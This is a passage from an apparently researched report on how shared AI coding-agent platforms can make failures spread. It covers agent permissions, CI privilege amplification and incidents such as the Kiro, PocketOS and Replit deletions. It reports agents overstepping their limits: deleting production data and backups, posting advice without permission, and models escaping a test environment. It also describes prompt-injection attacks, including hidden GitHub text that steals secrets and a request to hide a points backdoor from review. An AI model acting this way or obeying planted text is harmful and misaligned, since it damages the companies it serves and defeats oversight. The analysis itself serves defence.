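| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% → 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% → 89.7% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% → 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 fixed most of its own wrong solutions, so it could catch its own errors, although some of the fixes may have come from solving the problem a second time. Claude fixed few of its own wrong solutions, but GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's than Claude did, and it broke 13 of Claude's correct ones. Ten wrong solutions are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the reviewer's skill seems to matter at least as much as whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the code.

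Other results on how well models review code appear inconsistent. In *Broken by Default*, five older models reviewed 89 of their own vulnerable programs and recognised 70 (79%) as vulnerable. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models updated old code and then judged whether the new version still behaved the same way. They wrongly approved 32% of the 262 cases in which it did not. Cuadron and Gupta found that models reviewing finished code were right only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

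These figures can be reconciled because they measure different things. The first two cover only faulty programs, so a reviewer that rejected everything would score perfectly on them. Cuadron and Gupta also counted correct programs that the reviewer wrongly rejected. A reviewer with a high catch rate is of little use if it raises so many false alarms that engineers start ignoring it.

The risk of correlated failures also depends on whether a reviewer misses faults at random or misses the same kind every time. Suppose a reviewer overlooks 20% of faults, and an agent has put the same fault into four services. If the misses are random, all four copies pass review about once in 600 cases. If the missed 20% are all one kind of fault that the reviewer never notices, and the agent's fault is of that kind, all four copies pass every time.

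In *Articulate but Wrong*, five of the ten models missed almost none of their own errors, while the other five missed between 20% and 100%, a difference that an average would hide. A model's error rate did not predict which group it belonged to. The model that missed all of its own errors had changed the code's behaviour in 42% of cases, while another that changed it in 65% of cases missed none. A company therefore can't assume that an agent with a good coding record will also be a good reviewer.

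The problem extends to models from the same company. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. As a result, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer.

### From shared failures to β

The correlations of around 0.7 are not comparable to the 0.1 used for β in the 100-service example. They come from pairs of faulty programs that attempt the same problem. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues also left out problems that most of the programs solved and problems that were too hard for most of them. β depends on how often a fault in one service comes with the same fault in others, when those services do different jobs and most changes are correct.

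Researchers would need a different experiment to estimate this directly. They could ask one agent to make the same kind of change, such as adding retries, in 100 different services and count how many contain the same fault. They could then repeat this with several human teams to find out how much of the overlap would occur without the agent. Companies such as Spotify, which already send one instruction to many components at once, may have much of the agent data in their records.

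## How do permissions decide how far a failure spreads?

The clothing shop's agent could stop checkout, search and delivery tracking by deleting one line of settings because its role was too broad. A list of an agent's permissions isn't enough to predict how much it could damage, because an agent can use one permission to gain another.

### Where an agent gets its authority

An agent can act under its own role, under the role of the engineer who started it, or with credentials it finds on the machine where it runs.

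An agent's permissions can be quite narrow. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent can upload code only to a single branch, a separate line of work in progress, and GitHub prevents it from approving or merging its own pull requests. A company-wide platform has to work on many codebases, so its permissions tend to be broader. In Open-Inspect's *Background Agents*, an open-source platform modelled on Ramp's Inspect, all users share one set of credentials for downloading and uploading code. Its developers intend it only for organisations in which every user has access to the same code. In other organisations, an engineer could ask the agent for code that she has no permission to open. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) points out that anyone who takes over one employee's account could use the agent in the same way.

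Shared roles also tend to gain permissions. When a task fails because the agent lacks a permission, someone adds it, but an unneeded permission causes no failure, so nobody has a reason to remove it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that an agent can start with read-only access and gradually collect permissions to write and delete across several services. Suppose the shop has 40 services, and each service's team adds three permissions to one shared role. Every run of the agent then has 120 permissions, although a typical task needs only a few.

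An agent on an engineer's own computer usually borrows that engineer's credentials. According to AWS, developers often give agents their administrator role, a shared development role or even a production role unless their employer stops them. Companies make such roles broad because they trust people to know what not to touch. Borrowed roles also make later investigations harder because, as AWS notes in its security guidance page *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, the logs can't show whether the engineer or the agent acted.

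Credentials left on the machine are the hardest to track, because nobody decided to give them to the agent. A password in a forgotten settings file works for any program that can read the file. Goel calls this ambient authority. In a test reported in *SNARE* (2026), a paper about agents that exceed their instructions, four coding agents had to move an old database to a new format. All four exposed production credentials they found during the task. An engineer who reviewed only the agents' roles would not have known they could get these credentials.

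Agents need some credentials to be useful, so removing all of them isn't practical. Modal's *Running background agents in production* reports that Ramp's Inspect connects to GitHub, Slack, a CI system and two monitoring services.

### How far an agent can reach

An agent's reach is everything it can change through any chain of permitted steps, such as editing a file, starting another program or taking on a second role. If any step in a chain needs a person's approval, the agent can't complete that chain alone.

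Suppose the shop runs a separate agent for each of its 40 services. If all the agents use one role that can change any live service, each agent has a reach of 40. A careless command from any of them, such as one that deletes every setting with "old" in its name, could damage the whole shop. If each agent instead has its own role that can change only its own service, each has a reach of one.

If loss grows with the square of the number of failed services, the worst case is 1,600 units with the shared role and 1 unit with separate roles. Most mistakes would damage much less than an agent has access to, so the typical difference would be smaller. Separate roles don't help if all 40 agents receive the same bad instruction, because each agent can still break its own service.

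Now suppose the shop removes the login agent's permission to change live services. The agent can now edit only login's code and the deployment settings, a file that lists which version of each service should run. The release system checks this file every few minutes and installs the versions listed there. If the agent enters the wrong version for checkout, the release system will install it, because the release system has permission to change every live service.

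| Arrangement | Live services the login agent can change directly | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| One shared role | 40 | 40 |
| Separate roles | 1 | 1 |
| No production permission, but can edit the deployment settings | 0 | 40 |

The strictest-looking role therefore has the same reach as the shared one. The shop could let the agent edit only the line for login, but even that might not limit its reach to one service. If the line also specifies which role login runs under, the agent could give login the payments service's role and then write login code that changes payment records.

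Spotify merges most of its maintenance changes automatically. If a company's release system also deploys merged changes automatically, permission to edit a service's code is almost equivalent to permission to change the live service.

An agent's blast radius can be larger than its reach, because it includes damage to things the agent can't change. If customers must log in to check out, an agent that can change only the login service can still stop sales by breaking it.

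### Permissions that look harmless one at a time

Security teams often review each agent's permissions one by one to check whether the agent needs them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes two effects that such a review can miss.

Parisel calls the first one "gatekeeping." An agent may have no access to sensitive data but be able to approve access for others. For example, the shop might have an agent that handles access requests but can't open the customer database. A reviewer might rate it as low risk, even though it could approve a request from every other agent in the company.

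The other effect is composition, in which permissions that are harmless separately become harmful together. One shop agent might write a daily report on which services look unused, and another might switch off the services it lists. If the report lists checkout by mistake, the second agent can shut it down, even though the first agent has no permission to shut down anything.

To find such combinations, Parisel draws a map of the agents. An arrow goes from agent U to agent V if U can write something that V reads, or if the two can exchange messages. U's "effective autonomy" is then everything U may do, plus everything that any agent it can reach along the arrows may do:

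**effective autonomy of U = U's own permissions + the permissions of every agent reachable from U**

Large companies would have too many arrows to examine, so Parisel keeps only those between agents whose permissions are far apart in the company's structure. The distance between two resources is:

**distance = F / 2^(2D + 1)**

D is the depth of the smallest part of the company that contains both resources, where the whole company has depth 0. F is a sensitivity score between 1 and 2. In Parisel's example, finance and engineering both belong to the operations division, one level down, so D is 1. With F at 1.75, the distance between a finance resource and an engineering resource is 1.75 / 8, or about 0.22. Two resources in different finance teams have a D of 2 and are only about 0.05 apart. The company chooses the distance at which an arrow counts, which is also about 0.22 in this example.

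In the example, one agent needs permission to obtain a restricted release, and it writes the evidence that a second agent reads before deciding whether to grant that permission. Both agents have modest permissions and stay well within the example's single-agent limit of 0.5. The method still flags the pair because the first agent can influence a decision about its own access.

A person would struggle to do this check by hand. If forty agents have 25 permissions each, a patient reviewer could read through all 1,000, but comparing each permission with every permission held by the other agents could take up to 975,000 comparisons (40 × 39 × 25 × 25).

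The method probably produces many false alarms because it assumes that an agent that can influence another might get that other agent to do anything its permissions allow, and it ignores the order of events and any conditions on approvals. It can also miss serious risks, since it treats reading a database and deleting it as the same distance. Its sensitivity scores cover secrecy and unauthorised changes but not availability, so a company worried about outages would have to extend them. Parisel tested the method only on an invented company and presents the method as a way to find arrangements worth reviewing.

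### How CI widens an agent's authority

It is easy to overlook that an agent's code can use permissions the agent doesn't have when a CI system runs it. To test a pull request, a CI system has to run the code in it, often before anyone has read that code. The system may also have credentials for downloading private libraries, storing finished builds or deploying new versions. Tests are code too, and the agent usually writes them along with the change. If the agent writes a test that empties a database before each run, and the CI settings point to the wrong database, the test will use the CI system's permissions to empty that one, even if the agent has no access to it.

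An agent may run in a well-isolated container but start CI jobs that have production credentials and permission to deploy, which Goel calls privilege amplification. In a small experiment, Goel gave an agent based on GPT-5.1 a task involving a script that sent secrets out of the CI system. Without protections, the agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs. The result shows that an agent can act unsafely through CI jobs, but not how often an ordinary task would lead it to do so.

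GitHub's CI system normally treats Copilot like an outside contributor and doesn't test its code until a person approves the run. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off this requirement, as announced in GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the codebase or read the secrets stored for CI.

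The company added the option because waiting for approval delays the test results. Stripe's agents use those results to correct their own work, so requiring approval before every run would remove much of the benefit of leaving them unattended.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) traces the problem to the broad access that CI jobs share. Sharing access makes the jobs fast and easy to combine, which suits programs that do the same thing every time. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the same access can let its failures spread widely. How much access an agent gains depends on which credentials the CI system has during tests. If those credentials open only test systems, the agent gains fairly little.

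### What changes when an agent has a person's role

Suppose an engineer and an agent have the same role and make the same mistake, deleting the settings of one service after another. At one deletion a minute, the engineer would take 40 minutes to damage all 40 services, and a colleague would probably complain well before then. An agent can make thousands of calls in seconds, according to AWS. If the shop's alarm relies on a log that runs five minutes behind, the agent could take down all 40 services before the alarm goes off.

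Scripts run as fast as agents, and companies have given them broad permissions for years. But an engineer can read a script before running it and know which commands it will send, while an agent's code shows which tools it has but not which ones it will use.

Agents also do far more work under one role than a single engineer does. Ramp's Inspect ran a million sessions in roughly its first eight months, or about 4,000 a day. A harmful action that occurred in one session out of 100,000 would have happened about ten times. An engineer with the same role might not make that mistake in a whole career. Ramp's central team decides what agents may access, so an error in that decision could affect every session until someone corrects it.

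An engineer about to run an odd command may also ask a colleague first, or a colleague may notice and object. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do with harmless requests with unclear limits. In one case, the agent had to tidy a folder containing junk files and an old settings file with the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agent products deleted the credentials.

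The full test covered 500 such situations and about 7,500 runs. Three products that generally carry on without asking (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) exceeded their instructions in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product.

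The researchers designed every situation to tempt a careless agent, so these rates are much higher than a company should expect from everyday tasks. The models are also older than the best ones available in late 2026. But the large gap between products running the same model suggests that it matters a lot whether the agent stops to ask.

### Is a bad role equally dangerous with any tool?

An outage in December 2025 involved Amazon's coding agent Kiro. Amazon attributed it to a misconfigured role and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo replied that an AI agent made the error, even though a person could have.

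Amazon's argument is right about the worst case. An agent can do only what its role and other available credentials permit, and a tired engineer with the shop's shared role could also break all 40 services. Narrowing the role would protect the shop from both the agent and the engineer.

The expected damage also depends on how often people or agents misuse the role. Suppose engineers and agents each make a harmful mistake in one task out of 10,000. If engineers do 1,000 tasks a year under the role, the company can expect one such mistake every ten years. If agents do 100,000 tasks a year, it can expect ten every year. The agents' error rate would have to be 100 times lower than the engineers' for both to make the same number of harmful mistakes.

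The results from Qu and colleagues also suggest that some tools are more dangerous than others, since the same model overstepped about 25 times as often in one product as in another. It is still unknown whether agents overstep more often than people, because the researchers did not give engineers the same tasks, and a single outage is too little evidence to tell.

### What Teleport's survey found

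Teleport, which sells access-control software, takes a position close to Amazon's. Its chief executive blames the access that companies give to AI, not the AI itself. Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) is the main attempt so far to link excessive permissions to actual incidents. For the survey, Teleport commissioned a market research firm to interview 205 security and infrastructure leaders by telephone in December 2025.

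Among organisations whose AI systems had more access than they needed, 76% reported an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those that limited access to what the task required. These figures appear to include incidents that respondents only suspected, since 35% of all organisations had a confirmed incident and another 24% suspected one.

The report doesn't give the size of the two groups, but the overall rate of 59% implies that about 71% of the organisations were in the first. That leaves about 60 in the second, of which only about ten (17%) had an incident. The gap between the two groups' rates is still too large to be plausibly due to chance.

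The 71% estimate is also close to the 70% of respondents who said their AI had more access than a person in the same job would get, so Teleport may have used this answer to divide the groups. If so, most of the "over-privileged" organisations had given their AI only slightly more access than a person, because 51% of all respondents chose "slightly" and 19% chose "significantly".

The survey shows an association, but Teleport (2026) stated in its press release that excessive permissions "drive" higher incident rates. In the Teleport blog post *2026 Research*, Pitts (2026) similarly presents the gap as a reduction that other companies could achieve.

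Other explanations are possible. Companies that use AI more heavily probably give it more access and also have more opportunities for something to go wrong. Some of the survey's results hint at this. Financial firms, which Teleport considers early adopters, had an incident rate of 84%, and organisations that felt confident about their AI had more than twice the incident rate of the rest. Respondents who had suffered an incident may also have been more likely to decide afterwards that their AI had too much access.

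The survey's definition of "AI" covers much more than coding agents, including chat tools for searching company knowledge and systems that detect incidents. The survey counted organisations that had at least one incident, but didn't record how many services each incident affected. It therefore can't show whether narrower permissions keep failures small.

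## What do the known incidents show?

Accounts of individual incidents sometimes show how many services failed, which Teleport's survey does not. Most come from sources with a stake in the matter, such as anonymous employees or companies that sell the tools involved.

### Agents that deleted live systems

The outage involving Kiro, an AI coding tool from AWS, is the best-known case at a large company. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and the engineers did not need the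 second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

Amazon mainly disputes who was to blame. It says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The service, Cost Explorer, shows customers what they spend on AWS. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action.

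Amazon did not say in its statements whether the engineer authorised this deletion or had turned the requests off. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests nobody checked the step that caused the outage.

AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Decoder argues that this is hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim of simple user error. But the rule is consistent with both explanations, because a reviewer can stop an engineer's mistake as well as an agent's.

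The outage took down one AWS service, Cost Explorer, for 13 hours (13 service-hours). AWS's other services kept working, and the fault did not recur or spread. AWS says the outage affected one of its two regions in mainland China. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026), who advises companies on their AWS bills, says it affected the whole mainland China cloud and objects that "one of 39 regions" makes it sound smaller than it was. Amazon has not said what else the role could have changed, so the agent may have been able to do much more damage than it did.

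The newspaper's sources also described a second outage, involving another of the company's tools, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The company therefore acknowledges the event but has given too little detail to show what kind of failure it was.

A deletion at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, did far more damage to the business. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates it to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

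The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, and that volume held the production database. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups.

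The agent needed a token, a type of credential, to do this. Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF, says it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete production data. If that is right, other Railway customers who had created such tokens faced the same risk. Their services would have shared a permissions fault even if they shared no code.

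PocketOS is a clear case of a spreading fault. One request removed data that every customer relied on, and rental firms lost access to their reservations and customer records in an outage that lasted 30 hours. Railway at first seemed unable to recover anything, but Tom's Hardware reports that it later restored the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. The loss formula uses the length of the outage, so it could not have been applied if the data had never been recovered.

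Crane also asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. That list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked for an explanation after the fact will usually produce a plausible one, whether or not it is correct.

Individual developers have had similar accidents. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to posts by its owner, Jason Lemkin, reported in Fortune (2025). *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a course website while using Claude Code. A setup mistake on a new laptop led the automation to treat the live site as duplicates to clean up. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS, and later admitted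 that he had removed safety checks by letting the agent both plan and carry out the changes.

Kiro and the agent at PocketOS made much the same choice, to delete something and rebuild it. Engineers often do this with test systems, where it is quick and harmless, so models may well have learned it as a standard repair. If agents from different companies share this tendency, replacing one with another may not remove the danger. Two cases can't establish that the tendency is shared, especially since nobody reports the many times when deleting and rebuilding works.

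Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into live systems at OpenAI and other companies. This kind of failure can therefore also spread beyond the company where it starts.

### Bad advice that a person carried out

An agent can also contribute to an outage without changing anything itself. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times count of four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week in March 2026. In the best-documented one, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the outage began at about 2 p.m. Eastern time. User reports on the tracking site Downdetector peaked at about 22,000 and had fallen below 650 by 8:16 p.m. Amazon blamed "a software code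 deployment".

The following Tuesday, managers met to discuss the outages. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions, and CNBC also reported the deletion.

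Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company said none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

The note and Amazon's reply conflict less than the public argument suggests. "AI-assisted changes" is a wider category than AI-written code, and could include a change that an engineer made on an AI tool's advice. Amazon's reply also concerns outages from one week, while the note described a trend that began in the third quarter of 2025, so both could be accurate for the periods they cover.

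NDTV summarises more detailed documents obtained by Business Insider. On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. The incident caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon Q was one of its triggers. This is probably the incident in which the engineer followed the wiki advice, although this isn't stated directly in any source. The outage on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders. According to the documents, it happened because someone deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process. They don't list AI as a cause. If the figures are correct, the incident involving Amazon Q accounted for about 2% of the orders lost on those two days.

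Both were probably spreading faults. Amazon says its systems allowed the engineering team's error "to have broader impact than it should have". Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, an extract from the Business Insider article, describes updates that spread widely because control planes, the software that configures and manages other systems, lacked suitable safeguards. Some data corruption took hours to undo. In other cases, no rule required two people to authorise a change, or someone had bypassed the rule.

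Amazon's claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is only partly convincing. Missing safeguards explain why the mistake had such a broad impact, but not why the engineer made it. The engineer might have found the same outdated page without the AI tool, in which case the tool made little difference. But an AI tool that answers questions for a whole company can repeat an outdated instruction to everyone who asks. If several teams had acted on it, Amazon would have had the same mistake in several places, as well as one mistake with a broad impact. There is no public sign that this happened.

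The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied this. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary, stricter review and documentation requirements for about 335 critical retail systems. As reported, these requirements apply to critical changes whether or not an engineer used AI, so they don't contradict Amazon's denial of an AI-specific approval rule.

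Quinn thinks Amazon was protecting its reputation when it responded to the coverage. AWS normally responds to an outage with a short technical notice, and Quinn could not recall it ever demanding that a newspaper correct its coverage of one. Amazon published two rebuttals in three weeks after reporters linked outages to AI. Amazon also sells AI coding tools, which is a good reason to read its wording closely. But readers can't check the Financial Times's anonymous sources, and Amazon says the newspaper has corrected some of its initial claims.

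Meta had a similar incident the same month, although it exposed data instead of stopping a service. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* repeats an account from the news site The Information. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer there without permission. A second employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours unauthorised employees could open systems containing sensitive company and user data.

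Meta rated the incident at its second-highest level of severity. A spokesperson said that nobody had misused user data and that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. The spokesperson also said that the post had been labeled as AI-generated, but the second employee evidently acted on it anyway.

This was also a spreading fault, since one action exposed several systems. The agent did not need permission to change access to them, because the employee who read its post had that permission. The incidents at Meta and Amazon suggest that Parisel's map of which agents can influence one another should also include people. An agent that can only post on a forum still has some influence over everything its readers can change.

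### Many organisations patching at once

Organisations can also fail together without sharing an agent. In one week of November 2026, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and an internal communications system at the US National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the bank and NSA outages to badly installed security patches. The Washington Sun reported that the banks' chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same. Officials said a coordinated cyberattack was not the cause.

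AI models now find flaws so quickly that companies struggle to install all the fixes. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit the known flaws in the meantime.

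This can cause organisations that share no software to fail at the same time. Suppose three banks each install 100 patches a month, and one patch in 1,000 causes an outage. Each bank then has about a 10% chance of an outage in any month, and the chance that all three have one is about 0.1%. Now suppose a wave of newly found flaws raises the number of patches to 1,000 a month per bank, and rushed testing doubles the failure rate. Each bank's chance of an outage rises to 86%, and the chance that all three have one rises to 65%. The pressure to patch is a shared cause of failure, much like the humidity that affected the gas detectors in Rausand's example.

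The reports don't show that a shared agent wrote or installed the patches, so the November outages are evidence of correlated change but not of the dangers of a shared agent platform. The outages may include a repeated fault, if several banks installed the same defective patch, but no public account identifies the patches involved. Steinhauer expects the volume of patches to peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying problems, so this source of correlation may be temporary.

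The same thing could happen inside one company. If an AI tool found a flaw in a hundred services and the company's coding agent had to fix them all in a week, hurried testing would make every change riskier at the same time, even if the agent wrote each fix separately.

### A survey of engineering leaders

Individual cases can't show how common such incidents are. In July and August 2026, Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that develop critical software on complex codebases. Of these leaders, 81% said their organisation had experienced an outage or other production incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). Undo benefits if engineering leaders worry about faulty AI code.

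It wouldn't take many incidents to produce that result. If they occurred at random and at the same rate in every company, an average of about 1.7 per company in six months would be enough for 81% of companies to have at least one. Large companies have many incidents of all kinds. Where engineers use AI for most of their code, respondents could also link almost any incident to AI, whether or not it made the mistake. Respondents did not have to compare the incident rate with the rate before their companies adopted AI.

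Undo's figure isn't comparable with the 59% in Teleport's survey, which included suspected incidents and many other kinds of AI. Undo's survey also doesn't report how many services an incident affected or whether the same fault appeared in more than one.

In Undo's survey, 93% of leaders also said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of an issue's root cause. This result may matter more for correlated failures, because if engineers misdiagnose two copies of the same fault in different ways, their records will show two unrelated bugs. The survey didn't measure how often hallucinations lead to wrong diagnoses, only whether it had happened at least once. Undo also has a particular interest in this result because it sells help with diagnosis.

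### Is there a case of the same fault in many services?

| Case | What happened | What is disputed or unknown | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent, July 2025, and Grigorev's website, reported March 2026 | Agents deleted live data | Most details come from the developers affected | Neither |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Kiro deleted an environment, and one service was down for 13 hours | Whether to blame the tool or the role, and what else the role could change | Neither |
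| Amazon, March 2026 | The retail site had several outages, at least one after bad advice from an AI tool | How much AI contributed to earlier incidents | Spreading |
| Meta, March 2026 | An employee followed an agent's advice and exposed internal data | What the advice was, and how many systems it exposed | Spreading |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | An agent deleted the database and its backups | Why the agent chose to delete them | Spreading |
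| Banks and the NSA, November 2026 | Outages followed hurried patches | Which patches failed, and who wrote them | Correlated change without a shared agent |

The evidence on wide permissions is good. Amazon and PocketOS have both confirmed that agents at their companies used credentials that allowed more than the task required. These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often, because only the dramatic ones become news.

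There is much less evidence about AI-written code. None of the accounts establishes that such code caused the outage. The agents either acted directly on live systems or gave advice that a person followed. The closest example is a near miss that David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, described to Nolan. An AI assistant had written a single piece of code that looked valid but relied on faulty assumptions about the company's systems, and releasing it would have crashed the production database.

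There appears to be no public report of a company's services failing because one coding agent put the same fault into many of them. A clear case would require identifying the same defect in several services and tracing each copy to the agent. Nolan reports that CodeRabbit's analysis of 470 open-source pull requests found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-authored code as in human-written code, but a higher average doesn't show whether the same issues recur.

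One possible explanation is that such failures are rare. Reviewers and tests may catch most repeated faults before release, and the agent platforms are still new. The experiments on AI-written programs suggest that models repeat their mistakes, but they don't show how many of those mistakes get through a large company's checks.

Companies may also have such failures without recognising them. A deletion happens at a particular moment, and someone can usually identify the command responsible, whereas copies of a coding fault may fail months apart in different teams' services. Each team fixes its own bug and closes the report. Nobody will notice the pattern unless someone compares the reports and the company has kept track of which code the agent wrote.

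A company that does notice a correlated failure has little reason to announce it. A company that sells coding agents would be revealing a weakness in its own product. If the repeated fault is a security flaw, publishing it before engineers have fixed every copy would help attackers find the rest. Even ordinary incidents rarely get a detailed public account. The Stack points out that AWS publishes only about one full post-mortem a year, although Amazon reviews many more incidents internally.

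The lack of a public case is therefore weak evidence that the risk is small. Suppose 50 companies each ran an agent platform for a year under the conditions of the 100-service example, with one round of changes a week and β at 0.1. Each round has a 0.1% chance of a failure that hits every service, so together the companies would have 2.6 such failures on average and a 7% chance of having none. But if companies published one in ten of these failures, the chance of no public case would be 77%.

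## How could one attack reach many services?

The deletions at Amazon and PocketOS were accidents, which damage whatever they happen to hit. An attacker can target the most valuable thing within an agent's reach (everything the agent can change through permitted steps). Reach therefore predicts the likely damage from an attack better than it predicts the damage from a mistake.

A shared agent platform is an attractive target because a single weakness in it could let an attacker into every service that takes changes from it. Getting into 40 services with separate teams and tools might otherwise take 40 different weaknesses. The platform also holds many credentials, often runs unsupervised, and reads text written by outsiders, such as bug reports and web pages.

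### The confused deputy

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent treats that text as instructions. This can work because a model receives its instructions and the material for its task as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them.

Suppose a customer sends the clothing shop a bug report about a failed payment, and the report also asks for the shop's payment settings in the reply. The customer isn't allowed to see those settings, but the agent can read them and answer bug reports. If the agent complies, it becomes what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program led into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

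A permission check can't prevent this. It tests whether the agent's role may read the payment settings and reply to reports. The role allows both, and the check has no information about whether an attacker or an engineer investigating the failed payment requested them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on coding agents, lists this as an unsolved problem and argues that an agent's authority should depend on where an instruction came from as well as on the agent's permissions.

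Even with a reliable record of where each instruction came from, it would sometimes be hard to decide which ones the agent should follow. An engineer who asks the agent to fix the problem in a bug report wants the report's text to guide the work. Documentation also contains legitimate instructions, such as the commands for installing a library.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a real example from a small game bot whose owner has a coding agent build the features that players request. One player asked for a new command, which was the kind of work the agent was there to do, but also asked the agent to award that player a million points whenever anyone used the command and to keep this secret during review.

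### Planted text

In their main study, Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub for text that the site hides from human readers but agents still receive. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items.

The attackers seem to have chosen their targets carefully. Of the 43 attacks, 24 targeted an agent that the project itself ran, usually one that sorts new bug reports. Nine used the real names of the agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers must have read the project's setup files first. The most common goal, in 19 cases, was to steal secrets such as credentials.

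The search covered only hidden text on public GitHub, so it missed visible instructions and everything inside companies. Outsiders usually can't read the setup files of a company's internal platform, which makes a tailored attack harder. But internal agents read many of the same public pages as other agents. If most of a company's services use one library, an attacker who can edit that library's documentation can add text where agents working on any of those services may read it.

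### One page and 5,000 runs

Suppose the clothing shop's agent runs 5,000 times a week, a little more than a day's sessions at Ramp. In one week, 2% of the runs read a page that an attacker has planted, and 5% of those act on it. These percentages are illustrative. The expected number of harmful runs is:

**5,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 5**

If 100 runs read the page and each has a separate 5% chance of acting on it, the chance of at least one harmful run is:

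**1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%**

Now suppose every run uses the same credential, which can change all 40 of the shop's services. The attacker then needs only one of the five harmful runs, because any of them can damage all 40 services. If a harmful run damages every service it can, and loss grows with the square of the number of damaged services, the expected loss is about 1,590 units for the week.

If each run instead has a credential that can change only the service it is working on, the attack will still almost certainly damage at least one service. But if the runs are spread evenly across the services, it damages an average of 4.7 rather than 40, and the expected loss falls to about 26 units.

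A more resistant model helps less than one might expect while the credential is shared. The fraction of runs that act on the page would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01% to bring the weekly chance of a harmful run below 1%.

The 99.4% figure holds only if the runs are independent, and they may not be, since they share a model and read the same page. In the extreme case, the text has a 5% chance of working on the model, and if it works, all 100 runs act on it. The expected number of harmful runs is still five, but the chance of any harmful run is only 5%. Separate credentials would also help less in this case, because 100 harmful runs would reach most of the 40 services.

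### How often do current models follow planted instructions?

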